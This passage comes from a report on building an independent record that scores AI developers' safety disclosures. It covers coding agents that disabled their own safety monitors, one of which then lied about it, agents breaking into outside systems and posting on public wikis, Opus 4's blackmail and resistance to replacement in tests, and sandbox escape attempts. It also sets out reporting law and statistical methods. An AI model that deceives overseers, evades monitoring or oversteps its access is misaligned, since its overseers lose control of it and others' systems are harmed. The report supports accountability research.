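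Whoever keeps the record must publish the share of claims classed as not scorable alongside the shares for the other classes. Otherwise companies would benefit from being vague, and a company whose staff wanted to publish an exact failure rate would have a reason to write "rare" instead.

The record should also give the reason for each unscorable claim. The developer is responsible for vague wording, and for a missing test procedure unless it has a good security reason to withhold the procedure. But a developer should not be blamed if it published everything an outsider would need and nobody has run the test. For example, no outsider has yet tested Anthropic's 84% figure for blackmail.

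Developers could still lower their unscorable share by filling their cards with trivial, easily checked claims, such as scores on old public benchmarks. The record should therefore give a separate figure for safety claims, which were also the hardest to verify in Mahule's audit.

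## What the cases share and where they differ

The table below groups the cases by class. It leaves out individual benchmark scores and two still unconfirmed claims: that Sol emptied a production database, and that Mythos Preview found thousands of severe vulnerabilities.

| Claim | Later finding | Class | Alternative class | Discovery lag | Withholding interval | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
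| GPT-4o update: no warning | Sharp rise in flattery | Undisclosed | Underweighted | Up to 3 days | Disputed: zero, or at least 1 day | Disputed: OpenAI staff or users |
| OpenAI's web agents: no warning | About 18,000 posts on other people's sites | Undisclosed | Underweighted | 116 days | 14 to 75 days | Probably OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research model: no warning | Break-in at Hugging Face | Undisclosed | Underweighted | 10 days | 1 day | Hugging Face |
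| Three Anthropic models: no warning found | Break-ins at three organisations | Undisclosed (provisional) | Underweighted | 91 to 120 days | 6 to 7 days | Anthropic |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1: no warning found | Break-in at one company | Undisclosed (provisional) | Underweighted | Unknown | Probably at least 5 days | Unknown |
| Google's Gemini: no warning found | Break-ins at three companies | Undisclosed (provisional) | Underweighted | 110 to 140 days | Probably at least 49 days | Probably Irregular or Anthropic |
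| Sol ran code on an outside service during a test | It published private data from Hugging Face | Underweighted: size | None | 10 days | 1 day | Hugging Face |
| Opus 4 shows "no serious sycophancy" | It encouraged simulated users' delusions | Underweighted: size | None | 97 days | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Sol may delete important data | It deleted home directories | Accurately disclosed | Underweighted: decision | 0 days | Unknown | OpenAI |
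| Opus 4 deceives people and resists replacement in extreme tests | Apollo and OpenAI saw the same | Accurately disclosed | None | 0 days | Unknown | Anthropic and Apollo |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in building exploits | Results from AISI and Epoch AI agreed | Accurately disclosed | None | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Sol's rates of overreach "remain low" | Deletions, but no count of sessions | Not scorable | None | – | – | – |
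| Sol cannot attack hardened targets alone | It took part in the Hugging Face attack | Not scorable | Underweighted | – | – | – |
| Agents used outside systems in "rare cases" | Wiki posts, but no count of tasks | Not scorable | None | – | – | – |
| Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs | No outside run | Not scorable | None | – | – | – |
| Opus 4's extreme acts are easy to see | It hid milder deceptions | Not scorable | Underweighted | – | – | – |
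| Opus 4 is "roughly in line" with other models | Mixed results | Not scorable | Underweighted | – | – | – |
| Opus 4 lacks such tendencies in ordinary use | No outside data | Not scorable | None | – | – | – |
| Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent might help novices make biological weapons | A trial too small to settle it | Not scorable | Overstated | – | – | – |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding vulnerabilities | Mixed results | Not scorable | Overstated | – | – | – |
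| Abilities like those of Mythos Preview could do severe harm | No test so far | Not scorable | None | – | – | – |

There are 24 cases, counting Anthropic's three models and the two biology ratings separately. Eight are undisclosed, two underweighted, three accurately disclosed and 11 not scorable. None is classed as overstated, which is the hardest class to prove.

### Who found what, and how quickly

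Users found problems they could see while using a product, such as GPT-4o's flattery and Sol's deletion of home directories. Both became public within four days of general release. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. Developers found problems that only tests or internal records would show, including the break-ins in Anthropic's old test runs.

The Nightingale researchers could find the wiki posts because the agents had left them on public pages. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that the researchers had not been tipped off and were not auditing OpenAI's systems. The title is too strong, though, because OpenAI's own monitoring may have led its staff to the wiki in June.

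Most lags of three months or more involve models in training or testing, which had no customers to complain. The Hugging Face attack became public sooner because the victim published a notice. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the entry to 9 July, two days earlier than this report does, which would make the lag 12 days instead of 10. Opus 4's encouragement of delusions took 97 days to become public even though customers had the model, probably because the behaviour appeared only after several turns of conversation.

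Two incidents not yet scored show how much detection and notification can vary within one company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes when an agent bypassed network filters on 20 September. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic "kill switch" failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. By contrast, OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, which delivers health and social payments, that agents had breached one of its statistics portals. If the 84 days are counted from the breach, OpenAI may not have known about it for part of that time.

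In the break-in and wiki cases with known dates, the withholding interval was a week or less when the developer was the first to disclose its involvement, and at least two weeks when outsiders were first. Some of this difference is to be expected, because outsiders have more time to publish when a developer stays silent longer.

### Classes that depend on one judgement

How the GPT-4o, wiki and research-model cases are classified depends on how specific a warning has to be. OpenAI had published a related but general warning before each one. A scorer who accepted those warnings would move all three from undisclosed to underweighted, leaving five cases in each class.

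A scorer would class Sol's deletions as "underweighted: decision" if they didn't count protections that users can switch off as safeguards. They would class Mythos Preview's skill at finding vulnerabilities as "overstated" if they thought the results from curl and AISLE were enough evidence without a controlled comparison, and as "not scorable" otherwise.

The provisional classes for Anthropic, Meta and Google could change if someone found an earlier warning in the companies' documents.

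### Why these cases give no error rate

Ten of the 13 cases assigned one of the four classes (77%) are undisclosed or underweighted. This share doesn't measure how often developers' claims are wrong, because an undisclosed case contains no claim, and only five of the 13 test something a developer wrote. In addition, most of the cases are in this report because they attracted attention.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A developer makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. If 40% of the wrong claims attract attention, but outsiders publicly confirm only 2% of the correct ones, the public hears about 20 wrong claims and 19 correct ones. The apparent error rate is 51%, about ten times the true rate of 5%.

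The known cases also depend on where people search. According to Axios, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing further sites within hours of the first report on the wiki. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar names and phrases. This search would have missed agents that left no such traces.

WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) describes an OpenAI review that found its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and US Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. Transluce, a research lab, found a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site, apparently by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and Transluce each found something the other had not reported, so there are probably incidents that both missed.

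Twenty-two of the 24 cases concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and seven concern Claude Opus 4 alone. These companies publish many claims that outsiders can check, so the totals are no reason to think they behave worse than other developers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) also links agents from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to breaches since May, but the table includes no Moonshot case.

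Developers also influence which of their problems become known. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so another company could observe the same behaviour and publish nothing.

Incidents far outnumber public cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* adds that many are not public and most are not known to have caused harm.

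That total does not give an error rate either, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, all belonging to one case about a problem that Anthropic had disclosed.

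Outsiders have also had little time to examine recent models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If a problem started that day and took 110 days to become public, which is the shortest estimate for Google's break-ins, outsiders would learn of it on 22 December. Versions can also change quickly, as when OpenAI updated Sol in ChatGPT after four weeks.

### The AI Model Risk Catalog

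*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, AIES 2025) started from developers' documents instead of well-known failures. It drew on Hugging Face, which hosted 461,181 model cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 of these had a section on risks, limitations or similar topics, and about 85% of those sections contained no substantive information, mostly because the developer had left the template unfilled.

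The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, many of them copied. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories, then removed duplicates and reviewed the results by hand. The final catalog has 2,863 unique risks from 2,672 cards. In samples of 50, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 90% of the time on extraction and 84% on categories.

They then compared developers' warnings with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 frameworks, most of them academic, and the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports, held 869 incidents by January 2025. For this comparison they counted all 37,401 mentions, so a warning that many developers had copied counted each time it appeared.

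Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of developers' mentions and 27% of incidents. Technical failures and limitations made up 37% of developers' mentions and 24% of incidents. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 22% of incidents and 17% of researchers' risks, but only 4% of developers' mentions. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18% of researchers' risks, but under 2% of developers' mentions and 4% of incidents.

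Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot for developers. The percentages support the claim that developers give misuse little emphasis, but they don't show that developers failed to disclose it. A card that lists fraud as one of 25 risks has disclosed it, even though fraud makes up only 4% of the list. The study also doesn't match incidents to the cards of the models involved, so it can't show whether a particular warning was missing or too weak.

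The study has limited relevance to the cases in the table because most of its cards are not from frontier developers. It covers only Hugging Face, so it leaves out system cards that companies publish only on their own websites. Its data also predates the break-ins and wiki posts of 2026. AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of the risks developers disclosed and less than 1% of incidents.

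### Why a class does not establish a motive

"Undisclosed" means only that readers had no adequate warning. The developer may have decided to withhold what it knew. It may also have never tested for the problem, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, or run a test that missed it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4's sycophancy. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI probably did know about the wiki posts, however.

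Staff can also see signs of a problem without understanding them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI acknowledged that its researchers had missed the wider implications of an outage that agents had caused before the Hugging Face attack.

Even a company that knows about a problem and says nothing may not be trying to conceal it. OpenAI said it had kept silent about the wiki because it treated misalignment as a research topic. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by US representative Pat Ryan that OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack. His account weakens OpenAI's explanation and makes deliberate silence more likely, but legal caution could also explain the refusal.

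A dated list of the tests run before release would show whether anyone had looked for the problem. If someone had, saved transcripts would show whether the behaviour appeared and the grader missed it, or never appeared under the test conditions. Evidence of a decision to withhold would have to come from internal messages, alert records and earlier drafts of the card, especially if they gave reasons for removing a passage. In the wiki case, the date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission would at least prove that the company knew by then.

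Outside investigators received some of this evidence about the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The transcripts can show what the agents did and whether a monitor should have caught them, but not necessarily why managers decided to publish or stay silent. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review and gave the investigators only a few days on site. David Krueger, who researches responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. Investigators may therefore find it easier to get evidence about the models than about the company's decisions.

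## How to keep the record

News coverage brought most of the scored cases to light, and nobody had written down the developers' claims beforehand. The keeper of a standing record would instead collect claims before anyone knew which would fail, then look for evidence on all of them. The table sets out a protocol, with proposed time limits, for every general release by developers on a list fixed in advance.

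| When | Task |
|---|---|
| Release day | Save the card, the announcement, the release notes and every document they link to |
| Within two days | Extract the claims, fill in a checklist of problems and publish both with a time stamp |
| Every day | Compare the saved pages with the live ones automatically and log any change |
| 30, 90, 180 and 365 days after release | Search the same sources for every developer |
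| After each search | Have two coders score each finding separately |
| Before publishing a score | Give the developer and the finder ten business days to reply |
| After publishing it | Correct mistakes with a date, and leave the old score visible |

### Writing down the claims first

Saved copies need proof of their date. The keeper can publish a hash of each file, as Anthropic did for its unpatched vulnerabilities, and deposit the file with a public archive.

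Two days is a tight limit, but a finding can appear even sooner. Matt Shumer reported losing his files the day after the general release of GPT-5.6. If a finding comes out before the coders have finished, someone who has not seen the news should complete the extraction, and the keeper should mark those claims as late. A long card contains too many claims to follow, so the coders can take every claim in the summary and a random sample of 30 from the other chapters. If they chose the claims themselves, they would probably pick the ones that looked doubtful.

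For each claim, the coders record the exact words, the model version, the conditions, and the stated rate or severity. They also write down what results would show the claim to be underweighted, accurate or overstated. If they can't think of any such result, the claim can't be scored as worded, and they can say so on release day rather than after outsiders find a problem.

Extracting claims does not reveal what a developer left out, so the coders also go through a fixed checklist of perhaps 30 kinds of problem, such as destructive actions, flattery and unauthorised use of outside services, and note whether the developer has named each one. In September, it was hard to judge whether OpenAI had warned readers that its agents might write on strangers' websites, because everyone knew by then that the agents had done so. Coders completing a checklist in July could have recorded the answer without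 hindsight, if the checklist had included that problem. When a new kind of problem appears, the keeper adds it to the checklist for all developers from that day and marks the case that prompted the addition.

### Searching every developer equally

The keeper searches on the scheduled dates whether or not a model has been in the news, and records searches that find nothing. No discovery lag measured so far exceeds 140 days, so a search at 180 days would have come after all of those discoveries. After the first year, one search a year is enough while the model remains in use.

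The list of sources should include developers' own pages, incident databases, evaluators' reports, research papers, court filings, user forums and news in each developer's main languages. Searchers should use the same queries and spend the same time on each company. Nearly all the cases scored so far concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and equal searching would show how much of that imbalance comes from where people looked. The evidence will still be uneven, because a model with more users has more people to notice its faults.

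*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) gives a reason to keep a long list of sources. In 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, no single kind of watchdog dominated. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main market regulator, about 7%. In health care, where whistle-blowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

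The people who keep a record of AI disclosures can't offer such rewards, but they can give employees a secure way to send documents and a lawyer to advise them before they do. Evidence from employees can change a score. Without interviews with OpenAI staff, the sub-code for the GPT-4o update would have been "not established" instead of "known to the developer".

To find claims that hold up as well as claims that fail, the keeper should pay testers to repeat the tests behind a random sample of the claims that state a rate. Such repeats are rare. *Evaluation Cards*, a project that combines public test results for 5,816 models, found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold about half the time.

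### Measuring whether two coders agree

Two coders score each case without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree exaggerates their reliability, because two people who were guessing would sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

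Suppose two coders sort 50 cases into "undisclosed" and "other". They agree on 20 "undisclosed" cases and 20 "other" cases, and disagree on the remaining ten, five in each direction, so their agreement is 80%. Each coder uses each label half the time, so chance alone would give 50% agreement. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

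Kappa matters most when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose both coders choose "other" for 44 of the 50 cases and "undisclosed" for one. The first coder alone chooses "undisclosed" for three more cases, and the second alone does so for the remaining two. They agree on 90% of cases, but chance would give 87%, so kappa is only 0.23. The coders look reliable overall, but they agree on only one of the six cases that either of them called "undisclosed".

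*Evaluation Cards* reports that its reviewers reached kappas of 0.865 to 0.895 when they sorted 730 recommendations from research papers into categories. Scorers of disclosure gaps will probably agree less often, because they have to judge what a competent reader would have expected. In all eight undisclosed cases scored so far, "underweighted" was a plausible alternative. The keeper should publish kappa along with a table of the classes that scorers confuse.

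A third coder can settle disagreements, but kappa has to be calculated from the original answers. If kappa falls below about 0.6, the keeper should rewrite the unclear rule and have new coders score the cases again. Someone can replace company names with letters before scoring, although coders will still recognise famous incidents.

### Replies and corrections

Medical researchers have tried something similar. When a clinical trial begins, its investigators are supposed to register the outcomes they plan to measure, so that they can't later report only the ones that turned out well. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked these plans against the published results of every trial that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76%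 of the planned main outcomes and added more than five new outcomes without declaring them.

COMPare could give a meaningful percentage because it took every trial in the period instead of looking for suspicious ones. The team sent the journals correction letters about all 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of them, with a median delay of 99 days. Whoever keeps an AI record should therefore publish scores on their own site rather than wait for developers to amend their cards.

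The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, objected that COMPare's method ignored unpublished protocols and later amendments. COMPare had reason to insist on the earliest public plan, since investigators could change a later one to fit their results. But the editors were right that a legitimate change could look like a discrepancy. A similar dispute will arise whenever a developer says it corrected a claim before the finding came out. The daily log of changes to the developer's pages would settle most of these.

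Developers should be able to correct facts, supply evidence and have their reply published in full beside the score, but they should not be able to veto the score. A reply that relies on secret data should be published, but it should not change the class unless an independent person can inspect the data. The scorer should not treat a developer's silence as an admission. The keeper should also publish how many scores it has corrected for each developer and in which direction. If most corrections favoured one developer, the original scoring was probably unfair to it.

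### Models observed for different lengths of time

The record will include models released two years ago and models released last week. Comparing the share with a known problem would make the newer models look better, because outsiders have had less time to find problems in them. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients observed for different lengths of time, accounts for these differences.

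Suppose outsiders find problems in three models after 1, 3 and 6 months. Two other models are still clean when last observed, one at 3 months and the other at 8. The simple share with a problem by month 6 is three out of five, or 60%. But nobody knows whether the model last observed at 3 months would have stayed clean until month 6. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each model only for as long as someone was observing it:

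| Month | Models still observed and clean until then | Problems found | Estimated share still clean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The estimated share of models with a problem by month 6 is therefore 70%. By convention, the model last observed at 3 months still counts in month 3 and drops out afterwards. The estimate is very rough because it uses only five models, and a 95% interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

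Downing and colleagues (2017) applied this method to drugs in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments approved in that decade for a median of 11.7 years, and counted withdrawals, new warnings of the most serious kind and safety communications from the regulator. Of these treatments, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, and an estimated 30.8% had one within ten years of approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, so a study that stopped after two years would have missed most first events.

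AI models seldom stay in use for that long, a problem drug researchers face less often. For example, when OpenAI replaced the July version of Sol in ChatGPT, observation of that version ended there but continued in Codex. The record keeper should start a new entry for each version in each product, or they will count a successor's months of clean use as the earlier model's.

The method also assumes that observation of a model ends for reasons unrelated to its faults. If a company withdraws a model because staff have noticed a fault, treating it as a clean model makes the results look too good. The keeper should record why observation ended, and show how the estimate changes if every model withdrawn without explanation had a fault.

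### Estimating how many problems nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many problems two searches have missed. Suppose one search finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 6 in common. The second search found 6 of the 20 problems the first had found, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the problems that exist, its 15 finds imply a total of 50. The two searches together found 29 different problems, so about 21 remain unseen.

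These numbers are small, and a standard small-sample correction lowers the estimated total to 47, with a 95% interval that extends to about 68. The larger difficulty is that the estimate assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a problem found by the first search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second.

Real searches are rarely independent because some problems are much easier to see. Imagine 100 problems, of which 20 are conspicuous, and two searches that each have a 60% chance of finding a conspicuous problem and a 5% chance of finding an obscure one. On average, each search finds 16 problems and the two have 7.4 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 35, just over a third of the true number.

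Searchers also follow one another, as many did when they used phrases from the same German wiki to look for agents' messages. The error can go the other way if searchers divide the work. If one team reads code repositories and another reads forums, their finds will overlap little, even if there are few problems in total. Failing to match two reports of the same incident has the same effect, because they are counted as separate finds. If two searches have no finds in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

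The keeper should use capture–recapture only when two teams have covered the same developers, dates and kinds of problem without seeing each other's results. If both searches favour conspicuous problems, the keeper should treat the estimated total as a minimum.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, takes another approach. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to change auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. The study compared how much fraud came to light at these companies and at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Anthropic's review similarly put its old test runs under closer scrutiny. If an outside team could search the complete logs of a few randomly chosen tests, the keeper could compare its results with what was already public and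 estimate the share that usually goes unnoticed.

### Public reports of incidents and flaws

Incident databases make cases easy to find, but the number of entries is not a reliable count of cases, as the duplicate entries on Meta's break-in showed. Whoever keeps the record has to trace each entry back to its original evidence.

Flaw reports would be more useful for problems that never make the news. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for users and researchers to report flaws in AI systems, with fields for the affected version and evidence of the flaw. A record could import these reports directly, but its keeper would need to withhold dangerous details until the developer had time to fix the flaw.

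*Evaluation Cards* could supply repeat measurements and help match versions. Its software maps the different names that sources use for a model or benchmark to one identifier, and labels each result as the developer's own or an outsider's. It covers only test results, so it would not have helped with the deleted files or the messages on public wikis.

### OpenAI's reporting targets

Developers' own reports are the best source on problems inside their systems. On 16 September 2026, after outsiders exposed its agents' posts on public wikis, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment. Before then, it often waited until it could collect several examples into one report or add them to a system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

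Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then decide whether to disclose it, and an employee they overrule can appeal to senior leadership. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. The third track is for larger investigations, which often involve third parties. It has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Security or legal obligations can delay details on any track, but OpenAI may publish a first notice before it has finished investigating.

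OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). These priorities are sensible for researchers who want to learn something new but less suitable for a record of accuracy, because the hundredth example of a known problem may show that the published rate was too low.

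#### The October report

The first good test of the targets came in October, when OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the incidents to 3 and 6 October. OpenAI detected each one on the day it happened and published its report on 20 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). The day counts in the table start the day after detection and include the day of publication.

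| Detected | Calendar days to publication | Business days | Business days if 12 October was a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 3 October | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| Tuesday 6 October | 14 | 10 | 9 |

If the clock started at detection, OpenAI missed the six-day target for both incidents and met the 12-day target for both, with at most one day to spare for the first. Neither news account reports which track OpenAI chose, so these dates can't show that it broke its promise. Fried and Sabin also don't say when the clock starts. If it starts only when staff assign a case to a track, OpenAI could have met even the six-day target.

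The October report came much sooner after discovery than OpenAI's earlier disclosures did. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August for cases that OpenAI published with the framework on 16 September. Their withholding intervals were 114, 69 and 38 days, compared with 17 and 14 days in October.

Two fast reports do not show that OpenAI publishes most cases quickly, because the delay can't be measured for cases it never publishes. OpenAI described its first six reports as neither comprehensive nor representative of the severity of the incidents the framework covers, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. NDTV adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

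OpenAI could make its targets easy to check by stating in each report the date someone flagged the case, the track it was on and the date the clock started. It could also publish, every quarter, how many cases employees had flagged and how many it had disclosed, rejected or left open. Without this information, a company could avoid missing its targets by moving awkward cases to a track without a deadline.

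### Reports that the law requires

Legal deadlines are firmer, but the resulting reports mostly go to officials. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Constantin explains that these periods start when the developer becomes aware of the event, and that the reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

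California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The second October incident resembles the first part of this, because the agent told a programmer that it had not removed the monitor. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe rose materially. The public can't request the individual reports, and the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

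OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes external reporting among the steps for handling critical safety incidents. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document in May to explain how its practices align with the EU code and the California law. Whoever keeps the record can compare such promises with events only if somebody confirms the dates. Officials could do so without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the date each report arrived and the date the developer said it became aware of the event. They could hold back the entry until the victim had made repairs.

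Illinois's law SB 315 goes further in one respect, by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with its rules, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If those audits become public, they could help scorers apply the code "underweighted: decision", which often depends on whether a company broke its own rules.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instructions and compromise their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* also describes a Senate bill, S. 5601, that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report security incidents that pose an acute national security risk within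 72 hours. The bill is not law and would not make the reports public.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. They could learn what public evidence can't show, such as when staff first recognised a problem and whether a test for it existed.

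*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

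Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but the value of these arrangements will depend on their terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. A developer that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluators why.

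Evaluators could add a short list to each quarterly report showing which problems the company's staff had recognised, when they recognised them, and whether the company had disclosed them. Even a count of undisclosed problems would help readers judge how much of the evidence they are missing. Developers will object that staff would write down less if every note could end up on the list. That risk is real and is a reason to limit the list to problems that a safety team has formally assessed.

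Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them, and may want the company to invite them back. These evaluators should supply evidence for scores but not decide the scores, particularly since their own earlier tests may be part of a case.

### Who could run the record and pay for it

No organisation has both full access and full freedom to publish, so it is probably best to separate scoring from collecting confidential evidence.

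| Possible keeper | Likely access | Main source of money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Public documents, public models and voluntary tips | Research grants | Staff leave when a grant ends |
| Independent nonprofit | The same, plus evidence that companies choose to share | Foundations and small donors | Donors may have interests in AI companies |
| Evaluation company or nonprofit | Unreleased models and internal records, under contract | Developers or grants | Its own work may need scoring |
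| Government institute or regulator | Confidential incident reports and perhaps the power to demand more | Taxes | Secrecy rules and political pressure |
| Industry association | Whatever its members agree to share | Developers | Members can withhold evidence or money |

A university group or an independent nonprofit should do the scoring, because either can publish everything a score depends on. Evaluators and regulators could help by confirming dates or facts. The organization that keeps the record should accept no money from the companies it scores, except through a common fund that all developers pay into by a fixed formula and don't control. It should also publish its donors' investments in AI companies, and its coders should declare their own.

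The basic work is affordable. Suppose the record covers 40 releases a year, and two coders each spend three days on every card and half a day on each of the four searches. That comes to ten working days per release and 400 a year, or about two full-time jobs. Repeating tests would cost more, since some require specialists and large amounts of computing. The keeper could begin with the archive, the claims and the checklist and pay for repeat tests later, because the claims need to be written down before the findings are known.

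## From the record to a degree of trust

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its email, and the developer's system card does not mention agents sending unrequested messages. The model may still send them. The likelihood depends on how common the problem is among similar models and how reliably the developer mentions problems that turn out to be real. A scored record can provide estimates of both.

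### How much a developer's silence is worth

The calculation needs three numbers. The base rate is the share of comparable models that have the problem. The mention rate is the share of real problems that the developer names in its prior disclosure. An underweighted problem counts as mentioned. The false-warning rate is how often the developer warns of a problem when the model does not have it.

Take invented rates of 30%, 60% and 10%, and imagine 1,000 cases in which a model might have a problem:

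| | Developer warns | Developer does not warn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the problem | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Model does not have it | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The model has the problem in 120 of the 750 cases where the developer gives no warning, so silence lowers the probability of a problem from 30% to 16%. A warning raises it to 72% (180 out of 250).

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. If b is the base rate, m the mention rate and f the false-warning rate, then:

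P(problem, given silence) = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

P(problem, given a warning) = bm ÷ [bm + (1 − b)f]

If the developer mentioned 90% of real problems instead of 60%, the probability of a problem after silence would be only about 4.5%. If it warned equally often whether or not a problem was real, silence would be uninformative and the probability would stay at 30%.

The base rate matters too. Suppose a developer mentions a problem 60% of the time when its model has it. If one model in 20 has the problem, the chance that a model has it when the developer doesn't mention it is about 2%. If 60% of models have the problem, that chance is about 40%. A customer worried about a very common fault should therefore take little comfort from silence, even if the developer is fairly reliable.

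The false-warning rate matters much more for interpreting warnings than silence. Raising it from 10% to 30% would reduce the probability after a warning from 72% to 46%, but would increase the probability after silence only from 16% to 20%.

### Estimating the rates

Suppose outsiders have found 20 problems in a developer's models, and the developer had mentioned 12 of them. A simple way to estimate the mention rate is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With K mentions among N problems, the estimate is (K + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which here is 13/22, or 0.59. The 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.78.

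That uncertainty also affects the answer to the reader's question. With the other two rates unchanged, the probability after silence could be anywhere from 9% to 23%. If the record instead had 120 mentions among 200 problems, the range would narrow to 14% to 18%.

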